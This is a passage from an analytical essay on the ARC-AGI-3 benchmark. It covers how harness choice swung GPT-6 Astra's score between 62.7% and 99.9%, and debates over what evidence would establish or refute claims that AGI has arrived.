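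The 100% is easy to misread as an ordinary person's score. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that at least two of the ten or so people who tried each game finished it. In one public game, only 2 of 14 did. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published records that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games, so a model with that score would be about as good as an ordinary person.

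ARC Prize also changed the scoring after launch. It had compared players with the second-best human on each level, but found a level where an unlucky early choice made it impossible to match that human, however well someone played afterwards. It switched to the median human. This revision meets the standard above because the flaw showed up in the human data and the change slightly raised scores for both people and machines.

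In the same post, ARC Prize wrote: "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that two of the best models that spring scored only 0.43% (GPT-5.5) and 0.18% (Opus 4.7).

### One model, two scores

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness, the software that shows a model each frame of the game and passes on its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes both harnesses. Astra reasons privately before each move. The standard harness discards this reasoning and keeps only the notes the model writes. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, preserves the reasoning between requests and condenses it when it gets long.

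The two headline scores also came from different settings for how hard the model should think. At the maximum setting, Astra got 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter. At the next but one it got 54.8% and 99.9%. Other models show similar gaps. The table combines ARC Prize's figures with those that Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports from the organisation's December results:

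| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The choice of harness even changes the ranking. GPT-6.2 Astra beats Claude Fable 5.2 with the adapter and loses to it without.

With the adapter, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every effort setting, including the one with no extra reasoning. With the standard harness, its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. Since it could evidently work out the games, much of the variation in its standard score seems to reflect how well it coped with losing its earlier reasoning. Similarly, if someone learning a maze had her memory wiped after every step and kept only what she had written in a notebook, her result would depend as much on her note-taking as on her ability to learn mazes. ARC Prize believes that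 a future AGI should be able to solve the games even under these conditions. That may be a reasonable requirement, but the human testers kept their memories, so comparing Astra with them is fairer when it uses the adapter.

The harness alone cannot explain Astra's score, though The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* draws the opposite conclusion from the gap. OpenAI had tried the same two features, retained reasoning and condensed records, on its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. They raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, far below Astra's score on the harder private games.

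Some harnesses contribute much of the problem-solving. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% on the public games. ARC Prize does not accept public scores as a measure of progress, partly because people who design a harness can study those games first. It had also seen gains from a harness on one game fail to carry over to another. With a harness built at Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but it scored 0% on another game with or without the harness.

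ARC Prize had therefore decided in the spring that its official leaderboard would use no special harness. It now reports both scores. The news site The Decoder quotes Chollet as accepting settings that are available to every customer and weren't developed for ARC-AGI-3, as long as the settings and costs are reported. OpenAI had asked for a change that would benefit its own model, which is a reason for suspicion. But anyone can apply Chollet's criterion without looking at the scores, by checking whether ordinary products use the same settings. OpenAI says that ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex do.

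Either way, the score measures a model together with its software, as Bennett's view of intelligence would suggest. A company that wants to know how Astra will perform in its office should look at the score with the adapter, while the other score is more useful to a researcher comparing models under identical conditions.

### What would count as a pass?

ARC Prize called Astra's results a major milestone and added that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it had already said that saturating the benchmark would not be proof of AGI.

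ARC Prize's caution follows from its definition of AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Popper pointed out that one counterexample can refute a statement about *every* case, but no number of favourable cases can prove it. A single skill that people pick up easily and a system cannot therefore shows that the system isn't AGI in this sense, while passing any finite set of games doesn't show that it is. So ARC Prize can consistently treat failures as evidence against AGI and refuse to treat passes as proof.

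The drawback is that "this system is not AGI" becomes very hard to refute, since someone can always propose another skill. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the gap between AI and human-level intelligence "definitionally a moving target". Low scores at launch are also less informative than they look, because the designers looked for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. The fact that they could still find such tasks is more informative.

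In the post about o3, Chollet wrote that AGI will have arrived when it becomes "simply impossible" to create tasks that are easy for regular people but hard for AI. This was a good reply to the charge of moving the goalposts, because he said in advance what would end the series of benchmarks. The condition is still too vague, since designers who fail to find such a task can always say they haven't looked hard enough. They could fix that by limiting the search. For example, if fifty designers spent a year trying and could not produce a hundred games that most people finish and the system doesn't, Chollet would have to concede that AGI had arrived.

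On this measure, the series has been moving towards its end. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years, ARC-AGI-2 little more than one, and ARC-AGI-3 about five months, at least with the adapter. ARC Prize had also expected AI to need many more actions than people, even in games it eventually won, but with the adapter Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. This expectation was not an empty hypothesis, because results could clearly contradict it.

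According to Faisal, ARC-AGI-4 is due in early 2027 and will test invention, with tasks that call for new ideas rather than the application of known ones. ARC Prize notes that the current games, unlike most of life, have fixed rules and definite goals. That is a respectable reason for a new version, and anyone can see it without knowing how Astra did. But if ordinary people also struggle to invent what the new test demands, a machine's failure will not show that it lacks something they have. ARC Prize would then have abandoned Chollet's stopping condition without meeting it.

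### The dispute in *Nature*

Early in 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* that AI already had human-level general intelligence. They cited a range of evidence, of which success at the Turing test was only one part, and pointed out that we don't expect any single person to be good at everything.

Passing several tests can be much stronger evidence of general intelligence than passing one. If a general method passes a test 90% of the time and a narrow trick passes 30% of the time, one pass raises the probability that a system's method is general from 10% to only 25%. Three passes on unrelated tests raise it to 75%, provided that the system would need a new trick for each test. If one trick works on all three, the second and third passes add little evidence.

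Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus think there is one such trick. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in *Nature*, they argue that language models approximate the statistics of human text well enough to produce the right answers on many tests, without the flexibility that general intelligence requires. They compare this with a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them. The pigeons could then sort pictures they had never seen, but nobody concluded that they could reason about people.

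Their best evidence is an experiment in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. People and models often reached the same verdict. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident answers even when told that the matter was uncertain. The verdicts alone would not have revealed this difference. They also cite research on medical models that stayed accurate when key information was missing and became unstable when the researchers changed the questions slightly. A score that stays high when key information is removed does not measure how well the test-taker uses that information.

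Quattrociocchi and colleagues also accuse Chen and colleagues of weakening the meaning of AGI, which they say used to require flexibility across many environments and reliable performance in unfamiliar ones. This reverses the charge that sceptics move the goalposts by raising the standard after every success. Enthusiasts can also protect their claim from refutation, by lowering the standard until existing systems qualify.

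Some of the critics' premises were out of date within the year. They played down AI's successes in mathematics as isolated solutions to problems that had often remained open because few people had worked on them. But mathematicians had tried hard to solve two problems that AI has since resolved. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports OpenAI's result that the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid flow can sometimes "blow up", and the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. The critics could still maintain that the proofs recombine existing techniques, but many proofs by people do too, and the critics would need to say what kind of proof would not.

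The critics also wrote that models struggle with long chains of reasoning and with unfamiliar situations, and that they lack goals of their own. Astra's results count against the first two claims and perhaps slightly against the third, since nobody told it how to win the games. Because these were the critics' own criteria for general intelligence, the results are harder for them to dismiss than another high exam score. They have a better case on reliability outside tests, which Astra's success in games with fixed rules does little to answer. Their economic evidence is weaker, since some of it dates from 2023 and one study is a ten-year forecast for a period that is mostly still to come.

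The year's results also raised doubts about Chen and colleagues' claim. Within weeks of their essay, the best models scored below 1% on games that untrained people could finish, partly because the harness discarded the models' reasoning. But even when GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model, could keep its reasoning, it scored only 38.3% on the public games, below OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average person. Astra's success makes a similar claim about the systems of late 2026 more plausible, but it doesn't show that the claim was right about the systems of early 2026.

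### Announcing AGI

As soon as Astra came out, some industry leaders claimed that AGI had been achieved. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called the release the start of the AGI era and added: "For me personally, I do think we're there." The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither of them named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. No failure by Astra could therefore contradict their claims, which makes them as untestable as the position of a sceptic who keeps raising the standard. OpenAI's charter does define AGI, as systems that outperform people at most jobs, but a high score on a set of grid games is hardly evidence that Astra does so.

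The AGI Society, an organisation of AGI researchers, assessed Astra against tests proposed over the decades and concluded that there is "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI". These tests demand very different abilities: the Turing test requires conversation, the Nilsson test requires holding down ordinary jobs, and the coffee test requires a machine to walk into a strange house and make coffee. For several tests, the Society found evidence only from earlier GPT models, and other abilities had not been tested directly. It also warned against combining the achievements of different systems. OpenAI attributed its Navier-Stokes proof to an internal model more capable than Astra, so the proof provides little evidence about whether Astra is generally intelligent.

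One of the tests comes from Gary Marcus, who co-wrote the reply in *Nature*, and the policy researcher Miles Brundage. They listed ten very different tasks and said that a system that completed at least eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Marcus cited this list in his answer to Huang. Whatever the merits of the tasks, a sceptic who publishes such a list can lose the argument, because they have specified what would count against their view.

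Large sums can depend on what counts as AGI. In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. Under the terms announced then, OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and verification could end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods before 2030. The announcement did not specify which test the panel should use. If the panel chose ARC-AGI-3, it would have to decide whether a model may keep its reasoning between moves, and that decision would determine whether Astra passed.
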